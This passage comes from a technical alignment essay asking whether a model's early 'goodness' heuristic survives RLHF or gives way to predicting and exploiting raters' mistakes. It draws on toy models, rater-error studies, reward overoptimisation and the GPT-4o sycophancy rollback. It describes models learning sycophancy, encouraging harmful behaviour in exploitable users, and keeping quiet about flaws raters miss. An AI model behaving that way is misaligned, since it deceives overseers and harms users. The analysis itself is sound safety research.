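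Weight decay might seem to help the heuristic by stopping the weight on approval from growing without limit. In the two-feature model it does the opposite, because it shrinks each weight in proportion to its size and w_g starts out much larger. At ε = 1%, a weight decay of 0.001 brings the overtaking time down from 279 to about 240 units, and a weight decay of 0.01 brings it down to about 120. Training then settles at a point where

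w_a − w_g = 2εσ(d)/λ

with λ for the strength of the decay. The right-hand side is always positive, so approval always ends up ahead. Strong decay does keep its lead small. With λ = 0.1 the model gives the answer that the raters wrongly prefer a 52% chance, compared with 89% for λ = 0.001.

The choice of training algorithm could matter more than either. Developers mostly train language models with Adam or a close variant rather than plain gradient descent. Soudry and colleagues found that Adam didn't converge to the maximum-margin solution on a simple dataset where gradient descent did, so their theorem doesn't carry over directly. Adam also divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients, so a weak but steady push can move a parameter almost as fast as a strong one. If every batch is large enough to contain its share of disagreement cases, the pressure on w_a is weak but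 steady, and most of the 25-fold reduction could disappear. This is probably the most serious weakness in premise 3, which is about the size of the gradient, not how far the algorithm moves in response.

### Reinforcement learning and untried answers

In the two-feature model, as in reward model training, every comparison shows which answer the raters preferred, regardless of what the model would have said. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, acts only on answers the assistant has written. An assistant that always warns about the "/safedir" function never writes the friendly review, so training never rewards it for one.

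The alignment researcher Alex Turner builds a broader argument on this fact in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem*, which compares reward to a chisel. A sculptor's chisel doesn't have to look like the statue, and in Turner's view reward doesn't have to represent the goal a network ends up with. Reward supplies a series of updates on the situations the network actually meets, and each update strengthens whatever computation led to the rewarded action. Rewarding an agent for putting away trash, for example, strengthens its habit of noticing trash and putting it away. The updates can't strengthen a policy the agent never tried, even one that might have earned more reward. The current policy therefore determines what training can reinforce, and Turner recommends concentrating on the early and middle stages of training, when an agent's values are forming.

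Turner gives the example of an agent that has been rewarded one point for each raspberry it collected, and then reaches a maze containing a blueberry worth 100 points. If the agent never enters the maze, it gets no update towards blueberries, however many points they are worth. Mathematical guarantees that reinforcement learning finds the best policy generally assume that the agent keeps trying every action, including entering the maze.

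This protects a goodness heuristic more when the untried answer is unusual. A friendly code review is an ordinary answer. Assistants choose their words partly at random, and one that misses the path flaw one time in five will write the friendly review by accident and get rewarded for it. In an experiment where only 2% of users were exploitable, a model discovered what worked on them through ordinary random sampling alone. Turner's argument is stronger for elaborate strategies, such as working out which tests a rater will run and describing only those, because an assistant is unlikely to find them by chance.

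Pretraining also weakens the argument, because a language model may already take reward into account when reinforcement learning begins. Cotra raised the same objection to premise 1. Turner has since acknowledged that this is possible and that RLHF may well reinforce such reasoning.

### How slowly a rare policy grows

We can also calculate the effect of rarely trying a policy. Suppose an assistant has two complete policies, one based on goodness and one on approval prediction, and uses approval prediction with probability p. Raters give a reward of 1 for an answer they approve of and 0 otherwise. If the policies disagree in 1% of cases, approval prediction has an average advantage of 0.01 per case.

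Policy-gradient methods, the usual family of reinforcement learning algorithms for language models, adjust a score θ that sets the probability through p = σ(θ). They move θ in whatever direction raises the average reward, which gives

θ′ = 0.01·p(1 − p)

p′ = 0.01·p²(1 − p)²

When p is small, it grows slowly for two reasons. The assistant rarely tries approval prediction, so it rarely gets the reward for it, and a change in θ barely changes p when p is close to zero. Starting from p = 0.001, approval prediction takes about 101,000 time units to reach p = 0.5. If each policy has its own score, as in many versions of the method, it takes about 51,000.

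In replicator dynamics, a model of natural selection from evolutionary game theory, a type grows in proportion to its numbers and its advantage over the average. This gives p′ = 0.01·p(1 − p), which has only one factor of p, and the same change takes about 690 units.

| Starting probability of approval prediction | Time to even odds, policy gradient | Time to even odds, replicator dynamics |
|---|---|---|
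| 10% | 1,330 | 220 |
| 1% | 10,800 | 460 |
| 0.1% | 101,000 | 690 |
| 0.01% | 1,000,000 | 920 |

Under policy gradients, making the alternative ten times rarer makes the change take about ten times as long. This is much better protection than the two-feature model offers, but only if the alternative is rare. The assistant that misses the path flaw one time in five starts with a 20% chance of giving the friendly review in such cases, and that chance reaches 50% in about 650 units.

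Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, identified the extra factor of p as the reason policy-gradient methods adapt slowly once they have settled on an action. In one of their examples, a policy-gradient player plays matching pennies, which it wins by showing the same side of a coin as its opponent. The opponent shows heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. The player learns to show heads and is then slow to switch to tails, and it is even slower if the game includes a third option that always loses. Their fix changes one line of the algorithm so that updates bypass the step that turns scores into probabilities.

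So most of the 101,000 units come from the algorithm and not from the size of the reward. Developers have good reasons to want methods that learn faster from rare successes, for example on hard mathematics problems. If they adopt such methods, they could unintentionally remove much of this protection.

A small head start can matter even between two rare policies. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) describes a problem with three options, the worst of which starts with a 94% probability. When the best option started at 5% and the mediocre one at 1%, policy gradient came close to the best policy within 100 steps. With those two probabilities swapped, it first moved towards the mediocre option and took more than 7,000 steps to get away from it. If goodness and approval prediction both start out rare in a model that mostly does something worse, whichever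 is slightly more common could lead for a long time.

Training can even lower the best action's score at first. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (2021) constructs a sequence of linked decisions in which this score keeps dropping through a long initial stage while the scores of worse actions stay higher. The example is deliberately difficult, so it is weak evidence of how common such delays are in practice.

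None of these delays lasts forever in the idealised setting. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) analyses a mixture of fixed policies whose proportions change under policy-gradient training. It proves that the share of every policy with less than the highest average reward eventually shrinks to nothing. If several policies tie for the highest reward and some other policy does worse, the tied policy that started with the largest share increases its lead over the others it ties with. A goodness heuristic that came first would therefore gain from its head start if approval and goodness never disagreed. If they disagreed at any positive rate, the heuristic would eventually lose to an approval predictor that was always right.

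Their experiments suggest that reinforcement learning can work in roughly this way on a small language model. They taught a model to answer multiple-choice questions as "Alice" half the time and as "Bob" the other half. Alice correctly answered questions marked A and refused those marked B, and Bob did the reverse. After training with rewards on only the questions marked A, the model almost always answered as Alice. Its accuracy on questions marked B fell from 40% to zero, although they were the same questions with a different mark. Training had changed which policy the model used and left its ability to answer largely intact. But Alice began at 50%, and Bob earned nothing on the training questions. Reinforcement learning would have much more trouble picking up a policy that begins at 0.1% with an advantage of 0.01, and the experiment didn't test that case.

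### What the two models leave out

The largest omission from these models is the difficulty of learning to predict approval. The two-feature model receives a perfect prediction of the raters' approval as an input and only has to give it weight. The policy-gradient model has a complete approval-predicting policy ready to use. A real network would have to learn what its raters believe and where they go wrong, or at least connect information it already has about people to its choice of answers. Training would also act more slowly on a prediction that the network represented only weakly.

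Accuracy matters as well as speed. Suppose the network predicts its raters' approval correctly 80% of the time, and its errors are unrelated to whether goodness and approval disagree. The initial pressure on w_a is then 60% of what it was for a perfect predictor, so the network does start to use the prediction. But w_a stops growing at ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4, while w_g stays at 4.6, so the goodness heuristic still decides the disagreement cases however long training lasts. To overtake it, the approval prediction would have to be right more than 99% of the time, which is more often than goodness matches approval.

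This is the best support either model gives for the claim that replacement never happens. It doesn't depend on the barrier discussed earlier, in which each small step towards approval prediction lowers the score, but it does depend on the network's errors about its raters being spread evenly. A network that could recognise the cases where its raters go wrong would need to predict the raters well only in those cases.

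The policy-gradient model also leaves out the usual RLHF penalty for drifting away from an earlier version of the assistant. Suppose that in one disagreement case, the approved answer starts with a probability of 0.001 and earns one more point of reward than the good answer. The best trade-off between reward and penalty multiplies the approved answer's odds by exp(1/β), where β is the weight on the penalty, so the approved answer reaches even odds only if β is below about 0.145. The disagreement rate doesn't affect this threshold, because the penalty applies only where the assistant's answers change. With a heavier penalty, the good answer would stay more likely however long training continued. Each time developers reset the penalty to a newer version of the assistant, they would lose some of this protection.

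Finally, both models treat the raters' mistakes as one thing to learn. The 100 disagreement cases might include 30 in which raters dislike unfamiliar security warnings, 20 in which they prefer a confident tone, and 50 of other kinds. All 100 would reinforce a general model of the raters, while only a few would reinforce a narrow habit such as leaving out warnings about file paths. The narrow habit would be much easier to learn, though.

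## How often raters approve of what is not good

Premise 2 of the incumbency argument is that an early goodness heuristic fits nearly all the feedback. In the worked example, it fails to fit 100 of 10,000 ratings, but that number is invented. Judges' measured error rates range from a few percent to more than half, depending on the task and the judge.

Besides the raters' error rate, it matters how many of their errors are predictable and how much of the reward comes from cases where approval and goodness disagree. Those cases can account for a larger share of the reward than of the total number of cases.

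### Random errors and predictable errors

Suppose 200 of the 10,000 comparisons are like the "/safedir" review and pair a correct security warning with a friendly review that misses the flaw. The assistant already has a goodness heuristic that gives the better answer a 99% chance of approval.

If the raters' 100 mistakes are random, about two of them will fall among these 200 comparisons. If the logistic model has a feature for security warnings, each of the 198 approved warnings raises that feature's weight by 0.01, and each of the two rejected warnings lowers it by 0.99. The increases and decreases both total 1.98, so they cancel. The same happens with tone, length or any other feature of the answers. Even a perfect model of these raters would only predict that they prefer the better answer, which the goodness heuristic already chooses.

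Now suppose that all 100 mistakes fall among the security warnings, because the raters don't recognise certain flaws. The 100 approved warnings push the weight up by a total of 1, and the 100 rejected ones push it down by 99. An assistant that learns which flaws its raters recognise can win all 100 of the comparisons it used to lose. Unpredictable mistakes at the same 1% rate would not reward an assistant for modelling its raters.

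Random errors still do some damage, because they weaken the evidence for goodness. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), researchers randomly swapped labels in a preference dataset and trained reward models on the result. With 30% of labels swapped, one model still picked the preferred answer more than 61% of the time. But as the share of swapped labels rose, the scores followed answer length more closely.

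Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared the two kinds of error. They trained small language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and added controlled errors to the program that checked the answers. Random errors at rates of 20% and 50% slowed learning but mostly left final accuracy about the same. When the program instead accepted anything containing the word "python", one model learned to write Python-like code followed by an arbitrary number. Its final accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. This happened even though very few of its early answers had triggered the error. When a trigger worked only half the time, the model did not learn to use it.

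Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of automated checking in *Checking the Checkers* and similarly concluded that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate. In one of those studies, a model's score on a mathematics test rose from 5% to 72% even though the researchers had flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions. With correct rewards, it reached 76%. Another model, however, collapsed when 30% were flipped.

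The arithmetic experiment is a weak test of whether an established heuristic survives, because the models still had a lot to learn when the checker began to err, and no early heuristic was already winning nearly every reward. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, started from a model that its developer had already trained to be safe. They simulated users seeking advice about problems such as drug use, and made 2% of them reward the model for encouraging the harmful behaviour. The model learned to encourage those users while treating the rest properly. Its safe habits gave way where what users had written about themselves predicted that they would reward harmful advice.

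Random and systematic errors by human raters can be hard to tell apart. Tiredness can cause systematic errors as well as random slips. If tired raters tend to reject long explanations, for example, a model can learn that tendency. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that the condition raters are in while they work often pushes their choices in a consistent direction on certain prompts. Raters who share working conditions may share the bias, so a reward model is likely to learn it.

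### The share of reward at stake

In the two-feature model every comparison counts equally. Many reinforcement learning systems weight cases very differently. In GRPO, a widely used method, the assistant writes a group of answers to each request, and training adjusts it according to how far each answer's reward r_i is from the group's average:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

If every answer in the group earns the same reward, the differences are all zero and the assistant learns nothing from that request. Gupta and Joshi note that such groups are common. Suppose an assistant has learned to win approval with every answer to 9,000 of its 10,000 requests. It then learns only from the other 1,000. The 100 disagreement cases make up 10% of these, provided the assistant sometimes writes the answer that raters wrongly prefer. This share grows as the goodness heuristic does better on ordinary cases.

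Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies rare successes. If seven of eight reviews of the "/safedir" function include the warning and score 0, and one friendly review scores 1, the friendly review gets a push of +2.6 and each of the others gets −0.4. If the group were evenly split, the pushes would be +1 and −1.

Developers also choose how much weight each source of feedback gets. An OpenAI update that changed this weighting made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI released the update on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it on April 28.

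OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. User feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers, so it probably amplified the shift.

Giving users' ratings more weight would raise the share of reward that went to agreeable answers, even if users and raters made mistakes as often as before. OpenAI's checks before the launch missed the problem partly because they relied on similar judges. The small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and launched the model.

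The episode is some evidence against the incumbency argument, because in OpenAI's account a reward signal, rather than a habit that would last without one, had been keeping the model from flattering people. But the company describes each update as involving new post-training, so the model may not have had a long-established habit to lose. A narrow tendency to agree with people would explain the flattery as well as a general model of users would.

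### What people get wrong

Raters who favour agreement make predictable mistakes. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) took 15,000 comparisons from hh-rlhf, Anthropic's public dataset of human preferences. They had GPT-4 describe how the two answers in each comparison differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and fitted a logistic model to the raters' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. But raters also favoured truthful answers, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points.

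The 23 features predicted 71% of the held-out choices, and a 52-billion-parameter preference model did about equally well. The methods of the time thus got more than a quarter of the choices wrong, which suggests that the choices reflect a lot of random error or personal taste.

Agreeing with someone is a mistake only if they are wrong. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used an AI grader to separate justified from unjustified agreement in three datasets of human preferences. In hh-rlhf, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which recruited annotators in five countries to study differences in values. Much of this preference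 for agreement appeared where the user was right.

The datasets differed most when the user was wrong. When users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one. For the same kind of request, approval and goodness can therefore disagree often under one way of collecting ratings and rarely under another.

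People also make more mistakes on harder questions. Sharma and colleagues showed crowd workers a common misconception with two replies, one correcting it and one persuasively endorsing it. The workers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The preference model used to train Claude 2 chose the endorsement 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. These results are close to a worst case, because the researchers picked each endorsement as the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts.

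*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how often people misjudged a model's answers before and after RLHF. The training barely improved the answers, but it made people approve of them more often. In the study, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage, and ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge a program. The readers misjudged 40.8% of answers before RLHF and 48.2% after it when the reward model was trained on Chatbot Arena votes. With a reward model built for the task, their error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%. The students' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%.

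The increases are weaker evidence than they look. The ICLR blog post *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* found that the code had cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model never saw the passage, so training could reward arguments for being persuasive but hardly for being correct. When the critics repeated one reading experiment with full passages, a newer model and some smaller fixes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and higher reward no longer came with lower correctness.

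The critics didn't repeat the study with human judges, so nobody knows how much of the rise in human error would remain after these fixes. The error rates before RLHF are still informative because the readers had the passages. Careful, paid readers who had a few minutes misjudged between 31% and 43% of answers to hard questions, far more than the 1% in the worked example.

Estimates for whole datasets vary even more. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) puts the share of noisy labels at 3.6% in HelpSteer, 39% in hh-rlhf and 48% in SHP. Random choice would pick the worse of two answers 50% of the time, so the highest figures probably include many comparisons with no clearly better answer. Such comparisons favour approval prediction over goodness only if the raters' tastes are predictable.

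### What AI judges get wrong

Developers increasingly use language models as raters. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) reports that AI judges were right about 96% of the time when classifying items as accurate or not, but only 57% to 70% of the time on ambiguous items. With a plain prompt, ambiguous items made up about 8% of the judgements and 88% of the errors, and about four in five errors were too lenient. With a longer prompt that included examples, only about half the errors were too lenient, but the total number of errors rose slightly.

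Instructions can even require the judge to make a particular mistake. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a language model to write grading criteria for desirable qualities such as supportiveness and empathy. The criteria for "social harmony" rewarded answers that avoided contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained copies of a small model on criteria for 20 such qualities, and other copies on the opposite criteria. The first group wrongly agreed with users more often than the second, by 0.3 percentage points after ten training steps and by 3 points after 1,000. The researchers had picked qualities likely to have this effect, so the result shows how a systematic error builds up over training, but not how common such errors are.

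Different AI judges also tend to make the same mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI on 400 pairs of answers. Each judge was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they all made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have by chance. A majority vote was right 93% of the time, barely better than a single judge, whereas it would have been right about 98% of the time if their errors had been independent.

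*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found similar evidence. On a medical benchmark, three language models repeated 56% of the wrong verdicts of another kind of judge, compared with a baseline of 28%, though this is based on only 92 errors. Errors that several judges share are unlikely to be random, so a model in training could learn to predict them.

### Why the rate rises under optimisation

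A judge can err far more often on the answers that training selects than its error rate on a fixed set of answers suggests. Suppose one in 100 of an assistant's reviews contains a flaw that the judge mistakes for a strength, and the judge always scores such a review highest. If the assistant writes n reviews and keeps the highest-scoring one, that review has such a flaw whenever any of the n does, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

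| Reviews to choose from | Chance that the chosen review is flawed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 16 | 15% |
| 64 | 47% |
| 256 | 92% |

The judge makes the same mistake throughout, but the mistake shows up more and more often when answers are chosen by score. Reinforcement learning has a similar effect because it makes high-scoring answers more common.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human ratings were too expensive, they used a large reward model as the standard of quality and trained smaller reward models on comparisons it had labelled. They then optimised a language model against the smaller reward models. The scores from the smaller models kept rising, while the score from the large model rose at first and later fell.

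For choosing the best of n answers, the reference score followed

R = d(α − βd)

where d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's usual ones (the square root of the KL divergence), and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The score peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back where it started at twice that distance. Reinforcement learning gave a similar curve, with log d in place of the d inside the brackets. Larger reward models and more labelled comparisons both improved the results.

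The labels in this experiment contained no mistakes, since the reference model always marked the answer it scored higher. All the disagreement came from what the smaller models had failed to learn. So even if raters' approval never disagreed with goodness, a reward model trained on their ratings could still reward an assistant for bad answers.

A reward model can also turn random errors into systematic ones. If it learns from a few careless ratings to score a phrase highly, it will do so whenever the assistant uses that phrase. An assistant that exploits this has learned about the reward model rather than about people, and new human ratings would correct it.

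*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports the same rise and fall when developers train the assistant directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) applies the reasoning to questions in which users state false beliefs, where stronger optimisation selects answers from further into the tail of the reward distribution.

Errors also become harder to see as assistants improve. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, a checker working without reference answers rejected 68% of the wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one. Approval and goodness don't necessarily disagree more often as a result, because stronger models make fewer mistakes. If the weak model were wrong half the time and the strong one a tenth of the time, the checker would wrongly approve 16% of the weak model's answers and 8%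 of the strong one's. Approved mistakes would therefore fall only by about half while mistakes overall fell by four fifths. Developers also usually give stronger models harder work, on which they make more mistakes.

### Whether better judging protects the heuristic

Developers can do a lot to lower the disagreement rate. OpenAI's AI critics caught more planted bugs than its contractors did, and the corrected reading experiment shows how much it can help to give the assistant and its judge the passage under discussion. Some tasks can be graded without relying on opinion. In one test on mathematics problems reported by Gupta and Joshi, a program that compared answers with a key rejected 10.4% of correct answers but accepted no wrong ones, while an AI judge accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers.

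The program does little harm when it rejects good answers only for their format, since a model can change the format and stay correct. Egashira and colleagues saw this happen in their arithmetic experiment. Raters do more harm when they reject the "/safedir" warning, because that warning is what makes the review good.

Checks on code are easier to exploit than answer keys. In another study in Gupta and Joshi's review, a program searched for loopholes in a sample of software tasks. For 28.5% of the tasks, it found an incorrect fix that passed all the tests. But training on tests with loopholes doesn't always harm a model. When researchers trained a model on programming tests known to accept some wrong solutions, the tests inflated its training reward by about eight points, but its accuracy on new problems hardly changed.

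How much better judging protects a goodness heuristic depends on which errors it removes. Suppose each rater makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 comparisons, of which 60 are random and 40 are blind spots that all raters share. If three raters vote, two of them will make the same random slip only about once in 10,000 comparisons, so the vote removes nearly all the random errors and none of the shared ones. The two-feature model then gives these overtaking times, assuming that approval prediction captures the shared errors perfectly and the random ones not at all:

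| Errors removed | Disagreement rate left | Time until approval overtakes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00% | 700 |
| Nearly all the random errors | 0.41% | 810 |
| 36 of the 40 shared errors | 0.64% | 7,500 |

Voting more than halves the disagreement rate but barely delays the change. Removing most of the shared errors leaves a higher disagreement rate than voting does, but makes the heuristic last more than ten times as long. A developer who tracked only the overall rate would choose voting, even though it preserves the heuristic for less time.

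Developers need judges that make different errors in order to remove shared ones. Hossain and colleagues found that leading AI judges shared few errors with weaker, openly available ones, so combining the two groups added independent evidence. But the weaker judges were wrong more often, and the combined vote was slightly less accurate than that of the three leading judges alone.

Filtering can also change which errors a model learns to exploit. When Williams and colleagues used AI judges to remove problematic conversations from the training data, the harmful behaviour sometimes became subtler instead of disappearing, because training still rewarded any that the judges missed.

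Even so, errors that are hard to see are harder to exploit. Once raters and their AI critics catch ordinary security flaws, an assistant can benefit only from flaws that both miss, and it has to know which those are. An early assistant probably can't do that, so better judging gives a goodness heuristic more time to form and strengthen. A more capable assistant may be able to do it later, and its developers can't count those cases without a better judge than they already have.

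## What accumulated disagreements teach: exceptions, conditional rules or replacement

Rare disagreements add up over training. If approval and goodness disagree in 1% of cases, a batch of 64 comparisons usually contains one disagreement or none, but a run of a million comparisons contains about 10,000. Even if each batch has only a weak effect on the model, 10,000 examples may be enough for it to learn what its raters wrongly prefer.

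The two-feature model supports this reply to the incumbency argument, because approval eventually outweighed goodness in that model whenever the two disagreed at all. But the model could fit the disagreements only by giving approval more weight in every case. A large network can fit them in other ways, some of which leave the goodness heuristic determining nearly all its answers.

### Three ways to fit the same mistakes

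Suppose the ratings include the "/safedir" function, and the raters prefer the friendly review. A network can memorise this as an exception, so that it gives the friendly review for that function, and perhaps for close copies, but keeps reporting bugs everywhere else.

A model can also learn a conditional rule, under which it follows the goodness heuristic by default but does what it predicts raters will approve of when certain cues appear. The prediction can rest on a single fact about the raters, such as their distrust of warnings about file paths. An assistant with this rule leaves out those warnings, even for code it has never seen, but still reports other kinds of bugs.

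Finally, approval prediction can replace the heuristic. The assistant then reports most bugs, because raters reward that, but keeps quiet about any flaw it expects them to miss.

Nobody could tell these apart from the "/safedir" review itself. They differ on unfamiliar code:

| What the model learned | The "/safedir" function again | A path flaw in new code | A new kind of flaw that raters miss |
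|---|---|---|---|
| A memorised exception | Friendly review | Usually a warning | Warning |
| A conditional rule about file paths | Friendly review | Friendly review | Warning |
| Approval prediction throughout | Friendly review | Friendly review | Friendly review |

Changing the rater would also distinguish full approval prediction from the crude conditional rule. If the rater were a security engineer, full approval prediction would produce the warning about the path, while the crude conditional rule would still leave it out.

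### When exceptions become too expensive

We can roughly compare these outcomes by finding which has the shortest description length, the number of bits (binary digits) it takes to write down everything a model needs to reproduce the ratings.

Identifying one rating among a million takes log₂(1,000,000), or about 20 bits, so a model that keeps its goodness heuristic and lists exceptions needs about 20 bits for each one. If approval prediction takes 10,000 more bits to describe than the heuristic, it becomes the shorter description once there are more than 10,000/20 = 500 predictable exceptions, or 0.05% of the data. A disagreement rate of 1% gives 10,000 exceptions, twenty times that threshold.

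These bit counts are invented, and the threshold depends on them. If approval prediction took an extra million bits to encode, it would give the shorter total description only after 50,000 exceptions, or 5% of the data. If the model had already learned most of what approval prediction requires during pretraining, and the rest took only 1,000 extra bits, 50 exceptions would be enough.

The threshold also depends on how efficiently the model lists its exceptions. Listing them one at a time unnecessarily records their order. Describing the whole set at once takes log₂ C(1,000,000, k) bits, where C is the number of ways to choose k ratings out of a million. With this tighter code, 500 exceptions take about 6,200 bits instead of 10,000, and predicting approval gives a shorter total description only after about 860 exceptions.

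Only predictable mistakes count towards the threshold. Approval prediction also makes mistakes, and the model would have to list those too. With 10,000 disagreement cases and 20 bits per exception, approval prediction loses its advantage if it is wrong about more than 9,500 of the million ratings, so it has to be correct on about 99% of them, much as in the two-feature model.

Conditional rules change the comparison more than any of this. Suppose each rule costs 300 bits, enough to specify a cue and what raters prefer when it appears. A rule then pays for itself after 15 cases. For 10,000 predictable disagreement cases, the costs are:

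| How the model accounts for them | Extra bits |
|---|---|
| Lists each exception separately | 200,000 |
| Describes all the exceptions as one set | 80,800 |
| Learns 100 conditional rules | 30,000 |
| Predicts approval throughout | 10,000 |
| Learns 20 conditional rules | 6,000 |

If the raters have 20 blind spots, the shortest solution is for the model to keep its heuristic and add 20 rules for the exceptions. If they have 100, predicting approval throughout is shorter. The break-even point is about 33 kinds of mistake, whether there are 10,000 disagreement cases or 100,000. A large number of disagreements therefore favours replacing the heuristic only if they span many kinds of mistake.

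None of this shows that gradient descent finds the shortest account. Networks don't calculate description length, and how strongly training favours simple solutions is a separate question. But experiments on memorisation show a similar trade-off.

### Memorising the odd case

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, gave a definition of memorisation that researchers can measure. The memorisation score of training case i is

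mem(i) = P(correct on i after training with i) − P(correct on i after training without i)

where "correct" means matching the label in the training data, even if that label is wrong. Suppose 90% of models trained on the "/safedir" comparison give the friendly review for it, but only 5% do if developers leave that one comparison out. The score is 0.85, so the models have memorised an exception. If 88% still give the friendly review without it, the score is 0.02, and they must have learned the preference from other cases. With enough training runs, the score could therefore separate a memorised exception from a more general lesson.

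Feldman argues that memorising rare cases is often the best way to learn. Large datasets have a long tail of unusual types, many of which appear only once. A one-off case may be an outlier that will never recur, or the only example so far of a type that will turn up again. One example isn't enough to distinguish the two, so a learner does better to fit both. Feldman proved that a learner's expected error exceeds the best achievable by at least τ₁ for every one-off case it fails to fit. In a typical long-tailed dataset of 50,000 cases, τ₁ is about 0.47/50,000. About 17% of the cases appear only once, so failing to fit them would add about 7 percentage points to the learner's error.

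The same reasoning applies to a wrong label if it is still the learner's best guess. If a rater approves a bad answer to a very odd request, nothing else in the data contradicts the rating, so memorising it helps the model predict ratings. But if a rater wrongly rejects a report that code crashes on an empty list, the model can infer the usual preference from thousands of similar reports that were approved. Memorising the wrong rating would then make the model worse at predicting the next one.

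Memorised exceptions can still affect similar cases. Feldman's theory assumes that what a model learns about one case affects its answers to others of the same type. In later experiments, he and Chiyuan Zhang found many pairs of unusual, similar-looking images in which removing one from training made the model worse at recognising the other. An assistant that memorised the "/safedir" exception might therefore also keep quiet about a similar check on a folder called "/homedir". *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) was the first to test the theory empirically on language tasks. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) counts those results as support, but warns that memorising errors can hurt a model when there are many of them. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that models can also combine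 what they have memorised, which would spread an exception further.

How much a network memorises depends partly on its size. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained networks of different sizes to recognise blond hair in the celebrity photographs from the gradient starvation experiments. They gave the rare photographs of blond men extra weight, so that this group counted as much as any other. The smallest network misclassified 12.4% of its worst group in training and 25.6% in new photographs. The largest networks made no mistakes in training but misclassified more than 60% of their worst group, blond men, in new photographs. They had memorised the blond men they had seen and still relied on gender for the rest.

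Gender corresponds here to the goodness heuristic, because it fits most of the cases, and blond men correspond to the disagreement cases. The researchers' explanation is that large networks tend to memorise as few cases as possible. They proved a version of this for a linear model with a nearly noise-free shortcut, a noisier feature that tracks the true label, and many random features that the model can use to memorise individual cases. Among solutions that fit all the data, training ends at the one with the smallest weights w, and

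- with the shortcut, some solution has ‖w‖² ≤ c₁ + c₂·m/s
- with the noisier feature instead, every solution has ‖w‖² ≥ c₃·n/s

Here m is the number of cases that contradict the shortcut, n is the total number of cases, s is the strength of the random features, and the c's are constants. A model that uses the shortcut has to memorise only the m exceptions, while one that uses the noisier feature has to memorise a fixed fraction of the dataset. If at most one case in 2,001 contradicts the shortcut, a large enough model gets at least two thirds of new cases wrong in the group where it does worst.

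This result gives the goodness heuristic a way to last however long training continues. In the two-feature model, endless training led to approval prediction alone, but there the prediction was perfect and the model could not memorise anything. Suppose instead that a network mispredicts its raters on 5% of a million ratings, while goodness disagrees with approval on 1%. The network would then have to memorise 10,000 cases if it kept the heuristic, and 50,000 if it switched to predicting approval. It would keep the heuristic because that requires less memorisation, regardless of which tendency came first.

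Two features of RLHF weaken this protection. Memorising a case helps only if it recurs, so an assistant that constantly meets new requests can't reduce its losses that way. Developers may also, in effect, remove the cases that favour the heuristic. When Sagawa and colleagues discarded photographs until every group was the same size, keeping 3.4% of the data, a large network's worst-group error fell to 15.1%. GRPO has a similar effect, because the heuristic already gets most of the requests it learns nothing from right. If a network responds to this as Sagawa's did to the smaller dataset, it will be more likely to learn a general rule about its raters.

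### A shortcut and its counterexamples

Studies of language inference show how a few hundred counterexamples can affect a shortcut. In this task, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first. It can do well by assuming that the second follows whenever all its words appear in the first. The shortcut fails on pairs such as "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor".

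McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, searched MNLI, a standard training set of about 393,000 pairs, and found 2,158 pairs that supported this shortcut and 261 that contradicted it. For two narrower versions of the shortcut, the counts were 1,274 against 72 and 1,004 against 58. So between 5% and 11% of the relevant pairs were counterexamples, compared with 1% in the code-review example.

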